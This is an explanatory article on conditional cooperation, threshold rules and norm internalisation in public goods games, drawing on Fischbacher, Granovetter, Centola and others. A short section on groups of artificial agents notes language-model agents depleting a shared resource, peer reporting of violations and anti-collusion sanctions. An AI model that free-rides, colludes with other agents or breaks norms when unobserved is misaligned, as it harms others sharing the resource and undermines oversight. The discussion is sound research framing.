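# Conditional cooperation and threshold norm internalisation in public goods games and multi-agent systems

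## The public goods game, threshold rules and internalised norms

A public goods game is an experiment, or a mathematical model, in which each member of a group decides how much of their own money to put in a common pool. The experimenter multiplies the pool and divides it equally among all members, including those who gave nothing. Economists and biologists use the game to study problems like overfishing and pollution, where everyone gains if everyone holds back, but each person gains more by leaving the restraint to others. Many people still contribute, and many of them do so on the condition that others do too, which researchers call conditional cooperation. These people may give gradually more as others give more, or they may switch to contributing once enough others do. They may or may not continue when nobody is watching.

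### The linear game

Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001), in *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, gave each member of a group of four 20 tokens to keep or to put in the pool. The payoff of player i in such a game is

e − g_i + m·Σg_j

where e is the endowment (here 20), g_i is what the player contributes, and Σg_j is the sum of all contributions, the player's own included. The factor m is the marginal per-capita return, meaning what one contributed token pays back to each member of the group. In this experiment m was 0.4, which amounts to multiplying the pool by 1.6 and splitting it four ways.

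If nobody contributes, everyone ends with 20 tokens. If all four contribute everything, the pool holds 80 tokens and each player gets 0.4 × 80 = 32. If one player keeps everything while the other three contribute in full, the pool holds 60 and each player gets 24 from it. The three contributors therefore end with 24, while the free rider, who kept the original 20, ends with 44.

A player always earns the most by contributing nothing. A token is worth 1 to its owner if kept and 0.4 if contributed, so each contributed token costs the contributor 0.6, however much the others contribute.

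| Average contribution of the other three | Payoff from keeping all 20 | Payoff from contributing all 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 8 |
| 10 | 32 | 20 |
| 20 | 44 | 32 |

The gap is 12 tokens in every row. Keeping everything is a dominant strategy, meaning it is the best reply to anything the others might do. But the group gains from each contribution, because a contributed token returns 0.4 to each of four people. *Social Preferences, Beliefs and the Dynamics of Free Riding* (Fischbacher and Gächter, 2009) gives the private return as 0.4 and the social benefit as 1.6. In general, the dilemma exists for a group of n players when m lies between 1/n and 1. If m is above 1, players gain individually by contributing. If m is below 1/n, each contribution reduces the group's total earnings, so nobody should want others to contribute for the group's sake.

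The table also shows that the others' contributions change how much a player earns but never which choice earns more. A player who cares only about money and plays once therefore has no use for information about the others. Fischbacher and colleagues asked their subjects to state a contribution for each of the 21 possible averages of the other three, from 0 to 20, and a selfish subject should have written 0 in all 21 boxes. So a player who follows any rule of the form "I give if they give" must have a reason beyond the single round's payoff, such as future rounds, reputation, a taste for fairness or a norm.

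### Matching by degrees and switching at a threshold

On a square graph, the horizontal axis shows the other players' average contribution, from 0 to 20, and the vertical axis shows a player's own contribution on the same scale.

A matching rule is a sloping line on this graph. For a player who matches exactly, the line is the diagonal, so they give 12 when the others average 12. Many people match only in part. Fischbacher and Gächter call them "imperfect conditional cooperators". Their line also rises, but mostly below the diagonal. For example, someone who gives three quarters of what the others give contributes 9 when they average 12.

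Under a threshold rule, a player contributes everything if the others' average contribution reaches a set level, and otherwise nothing. If the threshold is 10, a graph of the player's contribution against the others' average is a step, which stays at zero below 10 and jumps to the maximum at 10. Changing the threshold moves the jump. A player with a threshold of zero always contributes everything and is a committed cooperator, while a player with a threshold above 20, the highest possible average, never contributes and is a free rider.

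An exact matcher and a threshold player respond very differently to the same drop in others' contributions. If the others drop from 10 tokens to 9, the matcher gives one token less and the threshold player gives 20 less. If they drop from 20 to 11, the matcher gives 9 less and the threshold player gives the same amount as before. The threshold player therefore keeps contributing despite considerable free riding, until the others fall below the threshold.

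The shape of a player's contribution rule also changes what the other players can gain. Suppose three players choose first and the fourth responds to their average. Fischbacher and colleagues point out that even selfish early movers may have reason to contribute if they expect the fourth to give more when they do. The strength of that reason depends on the fourth player's rule. Suppose the first three average 9 tokens and one of them adds three more, at a net cost of 1.8. An exact matcher responds with one extra token, which returns 0.4 to the early mover, so adding the tokens loses money. A player with a threshold of 10 responds with 20 tokens, which return 8.

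Averages can hide the difference between matching and switching, so a researcher has to look at individual schedules to tell them apart. Suppose 20 threshold players have thresholds from 1 to 20, with one player at each. When the others give 7 on average, seven players contribute everything and thirteen contribute nothing, so the mean contribution is also 7. The same is true at all other levels, so the mean schedule is the exact diagonal even though no player matches what the others give.

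In many models, an agent either contributes a fixed amount to benefit the group or contributes nothing. The horizontal axis then shows the share of the others who cooperate, and a conditional rule almost has to be a threshold rule because the agent cannot contribute part of the amount (unless it chooses at random, with a probability of cooperating that rises with the share). This is one reason why thresholds are common in theory, while experiments with 20 tokens allow contributions to rise gradually.

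### A threshold in the game

In this literature, "threshold" can also describe the payoff rather than a player's decision rule. In a threshold public goods game, also called a step-level or provision-point game, the group receives the good only if enough members contribute.

Pilgrim, Stewart and Raihani (2026), in *Social identity and cooperation co-evolve in a multilevel public goods game*, ran an online experiment whose simplest condition makes a clean example. Six players each receive one coin per round. A player who keeps the coin has 1. If at least four players invest theirs, all six receive 2, including those who kept. Consider one player's choice:

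- If two or fewer of the others invest, the target is out of reach. Keeping pays 1 and investing pays 0.
- If exactly three others invest, this player's coin decides the matter. Investing pays 2 and keeping pays 1.
- If four or five others invest, the group succeeds anyway. Keeping pays 3 and investing pays 2.

Here, unlike in the linear game, a player's best choice depends on what the others do. If we ignore strategies that involve chance, the game has two kinds of equilibrium, meaning situations in which nobody gains by changing only their own choice: exactly four players invest, or none do. Marks, Lehr and Brastow (2003), in *Cooperation Versus Free-Riding in a Threshold Public Goods Setting*, likewise note that provision-point games in general have several equilibria and no dominant strategy to free ride. Players are still tempted to free ride, but they also have to coordinate on which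 four will invest. Pilgrim and colleagues found that groups in this condition reached the target in 71.4% of rounds.

A threshold in the game's payoff is different from a threshold rule in the player's behaviour. In the step-level game, the selfish best reply is to invest when exactly three others invest and to keep the coin when fewer or more do. A player with a threshold rule ("invest if at least three others do") also invests when four or five others do, giving up a coin even though the good is already secure. Conversely, a player can follow a threshold rule in the linear game, where the payoff has no step. Below, "threshold rule" always refers to the player, and "step-level game" to the payoff.

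### What an agent does unobserved

Conditional rules describe how an agent responds to others, whereas norm internalisation concerns what the agent does when others cannot respond to it. *A Framework for the Psychology of Norms* (Sripada and Stich, 2012) defines a norm as a rule about what people must, may or must not do that holds whether or not a law or institution backs it. An agent internalises a norm when it becomes disposed to follow it even if doing so leaves the agent worse off and nobody can observe or punish a breach.

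Sripada and Stich take their everyday cases from the economist Robert Frank: people tip at a highway restaurant they will never revisit, carry their litter home from a deserted beach, and return lost wallets full of cash. Kelly, in *Internalized Norms and Intrinsic Motivations*, gives a contrasting case. A driver who loves speed stays under 55 miles an hour for fear of a ticket, then speeds up on a stretch of road that she knows has no police. Kelly calls a norm incentivised when someone follows it only for the sake of something else, as this driver does.

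Some accounts define internalisation by a change in a person's motives. Gavrilets and Richerson (2017), in *Collective action and the evolution of social norm internalization*, say that following an internalised norm becomes "an end in itself". In multi-agent systems research, according to *A Review of Norms and Normative Multiagent Systems*, Conte and colleagues define internalisation as a mental process that takes norms as input and produces new goals. These accounts may well be right about people, but ends and goals are hard to observe. The psychologist Cecilia Heyes (2023), in *Rethinking Norm Psychology*, also doubts that talk of inner rules is clear, because nobody has said how a mental representation of a rule differs from any other. She would rather define normativity by behaviour. Testing whether someone follows a norm when unobserved avoids these difficulties, and an experimenter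 can apply the test to a person, a simulated agent or a language model. The test is rough, because a single unobserved good deed may have some other cause. A single lapse is also weak evidence that a norm has not been internalised, since Sripada and Stich themselves allow that someone can hold a norm for its own sake and still break it when following it would require a large sacrifice.

Internalisation comes in two kinds, which differ in where the content of the norm comes from.

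*Polarize, Catalyze, Stabilize* (Odouard, Smirnova and Edelman, 2021) describes a simulation in which half of all actions go unobserved. It defines a majority internaliser as an agent that adopts whatever most of its group does, including defection, and keeps doing it even against its own interest.

A fixed-norm internaliser, as in the models of Gavrilets and Richerson, adopts a norm that is set from outside and stays the same however many others follow it. It still values contributing when hardly anyone else does, although the cost may outweigh that value.

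In an unobserved group of ten where three of the others contribute, a player who has internalised the majority's behaviour keeps its tokens, while one who has internalised a fixed outside norm contributes if its attachment to the norm is strong enough. Kido and Takezawa (2024), in *Coevolution of norm psychology and cooperation through exapted conformity*, include both tendencies in one model, with a separate weight for each. They call the outside norm "injunctive" and the majority's behaviour "descriptive", and note that descriptive norms can encourage selfishness when few others cooperate.

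### Why a threshold cooperator need not have internalised anything

Suppose a player in a repeated linear game contributes everything whenever at least two of her three partners did so in the last round. She may hold a norm of fair shares, but she may equally have worked out that her partners will stop giving if she stops, and that three rounds of full cooperation earn her 96 tokens, while one round of free riding followed by two of general defection earns 84. If she is motivated only by this calculation, she will keep her tokens once she is told that this is the last round and that nobody will ever learn what she gave. Before then, her behaviour would look the same under either motive. Her partners play the same role as the police in Kelly's example of the driver.

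Even in a single anonymous round, where this sort of strategy is no use, a conditional pattern of contributions does not by itself show that players are following a norm. Fischbacher and colleagues list altruism, "warm glow" (the pleasure of giving), dislike of inequality and reciprocity as motives that could produce such a pattern.

Threshold cooperation and norm internalisation are easy to confuse because they overlap in one place. A majority internaliser in an all-or-nothing game behaves like a threshold cooperator whose threshold is one half. Some definitions also build the condition into the norm. *Peer punishment promotes enforcement of bad social norms* describes norms as commitments to follow a rule provided that sufficiently many others share the commitment. *How we learn social norms* describes people who have internalised a norm as following it even when those around them do not,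 yet it lists the norm of "the majority" among those people can internalise. An agent that contributes unobserved while most of its group contributes, and stops when most of them stop, fits the first description but not the second.

Thresholds and internalisation are better measured separately, because someone who has internalised a fixed norm may show no threshold, and a strategic threshold cooperator may show no internalisation. An experiment can test for a threshold by varying what the others contribute while keeping observation constant. It can then test for internalisation by varying whether anyone can see the player's choice while keeping the others' contributions constant.

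### Groups of artificial agents

Both measurements matter to designers of artificial agents because those agents increasingly share limited resources. *Cooperative Profiles Predict Multi-Agent LLM Team Performance in AI for Science Workflows* (2026) compares a public goods game to a chain of agent teams in which one team's spending leaves less for the teams after it. *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) cites an earlier test, GovSim, in which most groups of language-model agents failed to preserve a renewable resource. Each agent usually sees only part of what the others do. *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (Ye and Steinhardt, 2026) studies systems in which agents act on their own observations and report one another's violations. A reported agent can lose all its later rewards, but a violation that no peer notices goes unpunished. Fines and prison don't work on programs, so *Mapping Human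 Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes substitutes such as penalties in the reward signal or the loss of tools and communication channels. The threat of punishment may not affect language models as it does people. In the experiments that *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) reports, the option to punish raised people's final-round contributions by about twelve tokens but lowered those of simulated players by between 0.25 and 2.32. When sanctions are this unreliable, cooperation depends heavily on the rule an agent follows without them.

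## How the mix of thresholds decides whether a group cooperates

Suppose every member of a group follows a threshold rule, but some contribute once a few others have and some wait until nearly everyone has. Granovetter (1978), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior*, showed how to calculate what such a group will do. The paper's main example is a riot, which each person joins once a certain share of the crowd has joined. The calculation works for any choice between two actions, including whether to contribute to a common pool.

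### From thresholds to cooperation

Let F(x) be the share of agents whose threshold is at most x. If a share r(t) of the group cooperates in round t, everyone with a threshold of r(t) or less cooperates in the next round:

r(t+1) = F(r(t))

For example, if 60% of the group cooperates now and 70% of the agents have thresholds of 60% or less, then 70% will cooperate in the next round. Rioters in Granovetter's model stay once they have joined, but contributors to a pool can stop, so the agents below decide again each round whether to cooperate.

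Cooperation holds steady at a fixed point, where F(r) = r. On a graph of F(x) against x, the fixed points lie where the curve meets the diagonal. Cooperation grows where the curve is above the diagonal and shrinks where it is below. A fixed point is therefore stable if the curve crosses from above to below, because small disturbances die out, and unstable if it crosses from below to above, because they grow. An unstable fixed point between two stable ones is a tipping point.

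Take a large population whose thresholds follow a bell curve with a mean of 25% and a standard deviation of 10 points. It has stable fixed points at just under 1% and at practically 100%, with a tipping point at about 14%. Two groups that start on either side of the tipping point move apart quickly:

| Round | Start at 10% | Start at 20% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 20% |
| 2 | 7% | 31% |
| 3 | 3% | 72% |
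| 4 | 2% | 100% |
| 5 | 1% | 100% |

The economist Thomas Schelling developed a similar model at about the same time. According to *Notes for a history of the critical mass model*, Schelling's main finding was that a group may have several equilibria.

Granovetter kept the mean threshold at 25 in a crowd of 100 and changed only the standard deviation. When nobody was participating at the start, participation settled at six people or fewer until the standard deviation reached about 12.2, where it jumped to nearly 100. A wider spread gives more people very low thresholds, which raises the left end of the curve. At that point the lower fixed point and the tipping point merge and disappear, so participation no longer stalls at a low level.

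### Ten agents

A small version of another of Granovetter's examples shows how much can depend on one agent. The first of ten agents needs no other cooperators before it contributes, the second needs one, and so on up to the tenth, which needs nine. The first agent contributes alone in the first round, and one more agent joins in each later round until all ten contribute in the tenth.

If the agent that needs one other contributor is replaced by one that needs two, only the first agent contributes, because no other agent will join a single contributor. In the linear game with 20 tokens each and a marginal per-capita return of 0.4, every member of the original group eventually earns 80 tokens a round. In the altered group, the lone contributor earns 8 and the other nine earn 28 each.

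The average threshold has barely moved, from 4.5 to 4.6. Replacing the agent that needs eight with one that needs nine would instead have produced the same average of 4.6, but eight agents would have cooperated. A group of ten agents that each need just one other has an average of only 1, and nobody ever starts. Macy and Evtushenko (2020), in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II*, give the exact condition for a group of N to go from no cooperation to full cooperation: for every whole number L from 0 to N − 1, more than L agents must have a threshold of L or less. The original ten only just meet this condition, because for every L exactly L + 1 of them have a threshold of L or less. Raising any threshold below nine would therefore prevent full cooperation.

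Inferring people's dispositions from a group's behaviour is therefore risky. Someone who watched nine of the altered ten keep their tokens round after round would probably call them free riders, although all nine would contribute if enough others did.

Luck in forming groups can have the same effect. Suppose an experimenter draws groups of ten from a large population in which thresholds 0 to 9 are equally common. With a probability of 35%, a group has no agent with threshold 0, so nobody contributes. With a probability of 13%, it has exactly one agent with threshold 0 and none with threshold 1, so only one agent contributes. Nearly half of all groups therefore end up with at most one contributor, though they come from the same population as the groups that succeed. Granovetter made this calculation for crowds of 100 and found that just over half fail in this way.

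### Beliefs, timing and neighbours

In the first round agents have no earlier behaviour to observe, so they act on their expectations. The original ten reach full cooperation whatever they expect, but the outcome for the altered ten depends on their initial expectations. If each expects at most one other contributor, the group settles at one contributor. If each expects two others, three agents contribute, a fourth joins in the next round, and the group climbs to ten. Full cooperation is therefore stable for this group too, but the group cannot reach it if everyone starts by expecting no contributions.

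Timing matters most near a tipping point. Suppose two of the altered ten are contributing, the agent that needs nobody and one of the two agents that need two others. If all ten reconsider at once, the second contributor sees only one other and stops, while the idle agent with the same threshold sees two and starts. The two swap places again every round, forever. If the agents reconsider one at a time, the result depends on which of these two moves first. If the idle one does, it joins and cooperation spreads to everyone, but if the contributing one does, it stops and the group is stuck at one contributor. Far from a tipping point, the order may hardly matter. Macy and Evtushenko got nearly identical results from simultaneous and one-at-a-time updating in simulated groups whose members sometimes made mistakes.

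The outcome also changes when agents see only part of the group. If the original ten sit round a table in order of their thresholds, each sees only its two neighbours. Each still needs the same share of cooperators as before, so the agent that needed four of nine now needs 44% of its neighbours to cooperate. One cooperating neighbour out of two is enough for that agent and everyone with a lower threshold, but the next agent needs 56%, so only five agents contribute. If the agent that needs no other cooperators sits between the agents that need eight and nine, it contributes alone.

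Granovetter studied a milder case, in which people see the whole crowd but count friends double. A person with a threshold of 50% would stay out of a riot with 48 participants in a crowd of 100. But if 15 of this person's 20 friends in the crowd are rioting, the weighted share is 63 out of 120, or 52.5%, and the person joins. Friendship can also stop a riot from spreading. In simulations of the crowd of 100 with evenly spaced thresholds, the usual result fell from 100 rioters to one under most of the friendship patterns that Granovetter's team tried.

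### Occasional mistakes

A mistake can restart a stalled group. Suppose only one agent in the altered group of ten is contributing, and the agent that needs three contributes by accident. Both agents that need two now see two contributors and join. The agent that made the mistake drops out for a round, then sees three contributors and comes back, and the rest follow. A mistake has much less effect when everyone is cooperating. If one agent fails to contribute for one round, at most the agent that needs nine drops out, and all ten are contributing again within two rounds.

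Macy and Evtushenko tested the effect of mistakes in larger groups. They replaced the sharp switch with a probability of cooperating,

p = 1 / (1 + e^(s(T − L)))

where T is the agent's threshold, L is the percentage of the group that cooperated in the last round, and s sets how sharp the switch is. With s at 0.2, agents departed from their thresholds about 3% of the time on average. The simulations drew 100 groups of 100 from the bell curve at Granovetter's critical point. Without mistakes, a quarter of the groups reached nearly full participation and the rest failed. With mistakes, practically all of them reached it within about 25 rounds. In groups of ten, mistakes helped much less, because small groups have wider gaps between thresholds and fewer members whose mistakes could bridge them.

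These agents err equally in both directions and otherwise keep to their thresholds. But many people in laboratory experiments give somewhat less than others do, which is one reason contributions there tend to decline gradually rather than climb.

### Why this is not a stag hunt

In a stag hunt, each of two hunters can go after a stag, which takes both of them to catch, or a hare, which either can catch alone. Half a stag is worth more than a hare, but a hunter who goes after the stag alone gets nothing. Each hunter does best by doing what the other does, so a hunter loses nothing by hunting stag only if the other does.

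In Granovetter's riot, too, a person's threshold is the point at which the benefits of joining begin to exceed the costs, because the risk of arrest falls as the crowd grows. The linear public goods game has no such point, since a player who contributes all 20 tokens loses 12 on net whatever the others do. The formula for r(t+1) still describes how threshold agents behave in the linear game, because it requires only that they have thresholds. But a fixed point with contributors is not an equilibrium of that game, since each contributor would earn more that round by stopping.

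Repeating the game does not solve this. Suppose all ten of the original agents are contributing and earning 80 each. If the agent that needs nine others to contribute stops for good, nobody else reacts, because nobody else needs nine. It then earns 92 in every round. The agent that needs eight now earns 72 by contributing and would earn 84 by stopping, and again no remaining contributor would react. At each step, the contributor with the highest threshold gains 12 tokens a round by stopping, until nobody contributes and everyone earns 20.

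The agent that contributes even if no one else does has a better reason to keep contributing. If it stopped while all ten were contributing, the others would drop out one after another, and its own earnings would fall from 80 to 20. A far-sighted egoist might therefore contribute first, but no egoist would be the tenth to join, so even when the game is repeated, something other than its payoffs has to keep all ten contributing.

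### Tipping points in coordination experiments

The best-known controlled experiments on tipping use coordination games, where players earn more by doing what most others do. Centola, Becker and colleagues (2018), in *Experimental evidence for tipping points in social convention*, recruited 194 people online and split them into ten groups of 20 to 30. In each round the software paired people at random and showed each pair a face, which both players named. They earned money if the names matched and lost money otherwise. Players saw only their own pair's choices and did not know their group's size.

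Every group soon settled on one name. The experimenters then added confederates who always used a different one. In the five groups where confederates made up 21% or less of the population, most of the other players kept the old name, and on average only 6% were using the new one at the end. In the five groups with 25% to 31% confederates, most of the other players switched. One of the groups that switched had only one more confederate than a group that didn't.

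Centola and colleagues use a model to explain how a quarter of a group can win over the rest. In the model, people choose the name that would have paid best against their recent partners. By chance, some people meet mostly confederates for a while and switch to the new name, which makes others more likely to meet it too. If people remember 12 interactions, close to what the players' choices suggested, the model predicts a tipping point of 24.3% in a large population. Shorter memories lower it. Centola and colleagues do not expect 25% to hold everywhere. *Mobility, Memory, and Network Structure in Agent-Based Models of Convention Tipping* (2026) gives 20–30% as the typical range for social conventions and notes that network structure and memory affect it.

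In *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020) studied 1,020 students in 54 groups, most with 20 members, without using confederates. Students met in random pairs and chose blue or green. At first everyone earned more from blue. Over the rounds, green became more profitable for one player after another, until it was better for everyone. Partners who chose different colours paid a penalty. The penalty was larger for players whose colour was rare in the group, so the first people to leave blue paid the most.

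The tipping point in this game is

0.5 − 0.5·b/p

where b is the extra income from one's preferred colour and p is the maximum penalty. A person's own threshold is lower if they believe that switching will bring the change forward. For someone who expects to speed it up by γ rounds, the threshold is 0.5 − 0.5·(1 + γ)·b/p. At a tipping point of 43%, b/p is 0.14, and going first makes sense only for someone who expects to save about six rounds. At 30%, saving one and a half rounds is enough. Andreoni and colleagues predicted that groups would almost always change when the tipping point was below 35% and rarely when it was above.

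| Condition | Tipping point | Groups that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Lower penalty | 23% | 5 of 6 |
| Higher benefit from change | 30% | 6 of 6 |
| Baseline | 43% | 0 of 6 |
| Players set the penalty | 40% on average | 1 of 6 |
| Poll on the preferred colour | 43% | 5 of 6 |
| Public information about preferences | 43% | 4 of 6 |
| Smaller groups | 43% | 3 of 6 |
| Faster feedback | 43% | 1 of 6 |
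| Reward for early movers | 43% | 3 of 6 |

The model correctly predicted the outcome in 23 of the 24 groups in the first four conditions and in all of Centola's groups. The poll and the public information changed only what people expected of each other, not the payoffs, much as a different starting belief restores cooperation among the altered ten agents. VoxEU's *Social tipping points and forecasting norm change*, which summarises the version published in 2021, reports change in ten of the twelve groups in these two conditions rather than nine. Most of those who led a change would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue throughout.

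More recent work measures thresholds directly. In *What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (2025) asked 399 people whether they would adopt a product if none, one, two, three or all four of their peers did. Adopting meant drawing from an urn of 40 balls, where a blue ball paid 300 points and an orange one paid nothing, while declining paid a certain 100 points. About 93% of the response patterns fitted a threshold, and the thresholds covered the whole range. They also depended on the product. When 90% of the balls were blue and all were visible, 83% of people needed at most one peer, but with half the balls hidden, only 36% did. This shift supports Granovetter's view that thresholds belong to a situation rather than to a person. However, people in this experiment followed others because others might know something about the urn, so the results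 don't show anyone's threshold for contributing to a public good.

### What carries over to public goods

Players in the naming game and the colour game earn more by going along with the new majority, but contributors in a linear public goods game do not earn more by joining a majority of contributors, so there is no reason to expect the same tipping points there. The calculation with F still applies to any group whose members follow threshold rules, and early movers and shared expectations still matter in such a group.

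A group could turn the linear game into a coordination game by penalising people who choose differently from others in the group. Under the penalty scheme of Andreoni and colleagues, a contribution that costs 12 tokens corresponds to b = −12. If the maximum penalty is 20 tokens, a player earns more by contributing only when more than 80% of the group contributes. Contributing never earns a player more if the maximum penalty is below 12 tokens.

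Suri and Watts (2010), in *Cooperation and contagion in web-based, networked public goods experiments*, tested committed cooperators in a public goods game without such penalties. In each ten-round game, 24 players were arranged in a network and each shared returns with five neighbours. In some games a computer secretly played four positions and contributed either everything or nothing throughout. Full contributors raised what their human neighbours gave, and non-contributors lowered it about as much. But the effect did not spread further. When the researchers placed full contributors in adjacent pairs, people two steps away gave slightly less than people in the same positions had given in all-human games. Jordan, Rand and colleagues, in *Contagion of cooperation in static and fluid social networks*, found that when people could change partners, selfishness spread from neighbour to neighbour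 but cooperation did not.

Four players in 24 is 17%, less than any minority that succeeded in the naming game, so a larger group of committed cooperators might still tip a public goods game into cooperation. But one of Suri and Watts's results counts against this. People with two full contributors among their five neighbours gave more than people with none, but less than people with one. Suri and Watts conclude that too much generosity encourages free riding. A threshold agent never responds this way, because it keeps cooperating however far the others' cooperation exceeds its threshold. Granovetter allowed for people who join at one level of participation and leave at a higher one, and warned that a group containing them may never reach a stable level of participation.

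## How experiments measure conditional cooperation

As the stalled group of ten illustrated, a person's contributions do not show what they would give if others gave more. Experimenters can instead use the strategy method, which the economist Reinhard Selten proposed in 1967, and ask players to state in advance what they would do in each possible situation. Fischbacher and colleagues adapted the method to the public goods game, and many later studies of conditional cooperation use their version.

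### The contribution table

The subjects were 44 students at the University of Zurich, none of them studying economics. They played the linear game described earlier, once, in groups of four. After ten control questions about the rules, each student made two kinds of decision without knowing what the others had chosen:

- The *unconditional contribution* was a single number of tokens, from 0 to 20.
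- The *contribution table* had 21 rows, one for each possible average contribution of the other three, rounded to a whole token. In each row the student entered what they would give in that case.

A student then threw a four-sided die to select one member of each group. That member's table determined their contribution, while the other three gave their unconditional contributions.

Suppose the four members of a group choose unconditional contributions of 4, 6, 8 and 10, and the die selects the one who chose 10. The other three average 6. If her table has a 5 in the row for 6, she contributes 5 instead of 10. The pool then holds 23 tokens and pays 0.4 × 23 = 9.2 to each member, so she ends with 24.2. If the die had selected the member who chose 4, the others would have averaged 8, and the row for 8 in that member's table would have set the contribution.

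Only one table per group can count, because if all four did, each contribution would depend on the other three and there would be no fixed average to look up. Since nobody knows in advance whose table will count, everyone has a reason to take both decisions seriously. The money at stake is modest, though. If all averages are equally likely, a student who matches the others' average in every row earns on average only 1.5 tokens less than one who enters zeros throughout.

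The table separates a person's rule from their expectations. In an ordinary game, a student who gives 3 tokens may be selfish or may expect the others to give little. The row for 12 shows what the student would give if the others averaged 12, however unlikely the student thinks that is. Because the game ends after one round, nobody can build a reputation by answering generously.

Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, whose entries rose with the others' average. Four of them matched that average exactly in every row. Most of the rest gave less, and only 11.9% of conditional cooperators' entries exceeded it. Thirteen students, about 30%, were free riders who entered zero in all 21 rows. Another six had hump-shaped schedules, roughly matching the others' average up to 10 tokens and giving less and less beyond that. Of the remaining three, one always gave a single token and two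 showed no clear pattern. The unconditional contributions mostly agreed with the tables, averaging 8.4 tokens among conditional cooperators and 2.0 among free riders.

These shares are rough estimates because they come from 44 people at one university. The 95% confidence intervals are about 35% to 65% for conditional cooperators and 18% to 44% for free riders.

### Shares in larger samples

In *Conditional cooperation*, Thöni and Volk (2018) pooled 17 replications with more than 7,000 people and found that researchers had not always used the same criteria to sort schedules into types. The original rule counts someone as a conditional cooperator if their entries rise consistently enough with the others' average, meaning that the rank correlation between the two is positive and significant at the 1% level. But the original study had no exact rule for hump-shaped schedules, so some schedules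 could fit two types. Thöni and Volk tightened the definitions and added a type for people who give the same amount, above zero, whatever the others do. Conditional cooperation remained the most common pattern and free riding was frequent, but hardly anyone gave a substantial amount unconditionally.

*Identifying Latent Intentions via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports pooled shares of 61.3% conditional cooperators and 19.2% free riders from 7,107 schedules. It lists another 10.4% as "full contributors", which is probably a labelling error, because Thöni and Volk describe unconditional cooperation as very rare, and *Partial exploiters sustain cooperation* (Otsubo, Kido and Mori, 2026) cites their review for a share of about 10% with hump-shaped schedules.

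Results from smaller studies vary around these figures. *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game* and *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference* both used contribution tables. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* (2025) asked the questions in an unpaid online survey of 265 Hungarians, mostly students. *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* (2025) instead classified people in 134 Honduran villages by how they responded to one another over repeated rounds.

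| Study | People | Conditional cooperators | Free riders | Hump-shaped | Other |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fischbacher and colleagues | 44 | 50% | 30% | 14% | 7% |
| Thöni and Volk | 7,107 | 61% | 19% | about 10% | about 9% |
| *The signaling role of feedback in the repeated public goods game* | 96 | 53% | 21% | not separate | 26% |
| *Long-lasting effects of incentives and social preference* | 120 | 68% | 22% | not separate | 11% |
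| *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game*, original criteria | 265 | 80% | 7% | 1% | 11% |
| *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths* | about 2,590 | 48% | 9% | 3% | 40% |

Differing definitions account for some of this variation. Some researchers count only people who never give anything as free riders, while others include anyone who never gives more than a quarter of their money. In the Hungarian survey, the looser rule raises the share of free riders from 6.8% to 10.6%. Requiring conditional cooperators to give at least as much as the others in every row has a larger effect, lowering their share from 80% to 59%.

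The Hungarian respondents also risked no money by giving generous answers, although *New Categories* cites several experiments in which payment made no difference to contributions. Even in paid experiments, some people may fill in a rising schedule because they misunderstand the game. Katuščák and Miklánek (2025), in *What drives conditional cooperation in public good games?*, attribute at least 40% of conditional behaviour to confusion and similar factors.

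### Matching or switching

These shares don't show how many people raise their contributions gradually and how many switch at a threshold, because the usual definition of a conditional cooperator covers both. For example, someone might give nothing when the others average less than 10 tokens and all 20 when they average 10 or more. The rank correlation between this person's contributions and the others' average is 0.87, well above what the 1% criterion requires. Any all-or-nothing schedule with a threshold between 3 and 18 tokens also passes. Someone who always gives half of what the others give has a correlation of 1, the same as someone who matches them exactly.

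The slope of a person's schedule does not reliably show whether they have a threshold. Kovacs, Dunaiski and colleagues (2024), in *The determinants of trust*, fitted a straight line to each person's answers in a game with 10 units of money and used its slope to measure conditional cooperation. A person who gives nothing until the others average 9, and then gives all 10, has a slope of 0.82. Someone who always gives four fifths of the others' average has almost the same slope, 0.8.

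*New Categories* describes an analysis by Fallucchi and colleagues in which a computer grouped similar schedules. It distinguished strong conditional cooperators, who match the others, from weak ones, who give at most half as much. No group of threshold players emerged, but this kind of analysis could easily miss them. Suppose the distance between two schedules is the sum of the absolute differences between their 21 entries. All-or-nothing schedules with thresholds of 6 and 14 are then 160 tokens apart but only 120 and 112 tokens from exact matching, so a program that groups nearby schedules would tend to put both with the matchers.

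Exact matchers made up 9% of the Zurich students and 42.6% of the Hungarian respondents. *New Categories of Conditional Contribution Strategies in the Public Goods Game* has no category for step-shaped schedules, but its categories do limit how common some of them can be. A person who gives nothing below a threshold and everything above it, with the threshold anywhere between the extremes, gives less than the others just below the threshold and more than the others just above it. Only two of the paper's ten categories can contain such a schedule, "conditional contributors" (6.4%) and "others" (7.6%), so at most 14% of these respondents can have had this kind of threshold. The true share may be far lower, since both categories also include schedules of other shapes. Smaller steps, such as from nothing to half, could fall into other categories. The sample is also weak evidence on this point,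 because only 138 of the 265 respondents answered both questions about the rules correctly.

People with hump-shaped schedules follow neither rule. They contribute less when others' average contribution is high, which resembles the drop Suri and Watts saw among people with two full contributors beside them.

Repeated games show signs of switching. *Identifying Latent Intentions* sorted players of ten-round games into six groups by how their contributions changed over the game. Members of one group, which the paper calls "threshold switchers", started close to full contributions and then changed abruptly to lasting free riding, some early in the game and some late. A threshold rule would produce this pattern if the others' contributions fell below the threshold, but so would a sudden change of mind about the game. The grouping is also loose, since the six groups account for only 29.5% of the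 variation in how people played.

Games with only two options cannot show whether conditional cooperation has a threshold. In *Position Uncertainty in a Prisoner's Dilemma Game* (2025), for example, players choose in turn whether to cooperate. The model assumes a threshold by defining a conditional cooperator as someone who cooperates after seeing at least one earlier player do so.

There is little evidence that people use sharp thresholds in public goods games, partly because few researchers have looked for them. They could use existing tables to measure the largest share of each schedule's rise that happens between two neighbouring rows. This share is a twentieth for an exact matcher and the whole rise for an all-or-nothing threshold player.

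### Whether people keep their type

Granovetter's calculation assumes that each person's threshold stays the same from round to round. If people change type when the payoffs change, the same group may cooperate in one game but not in another.

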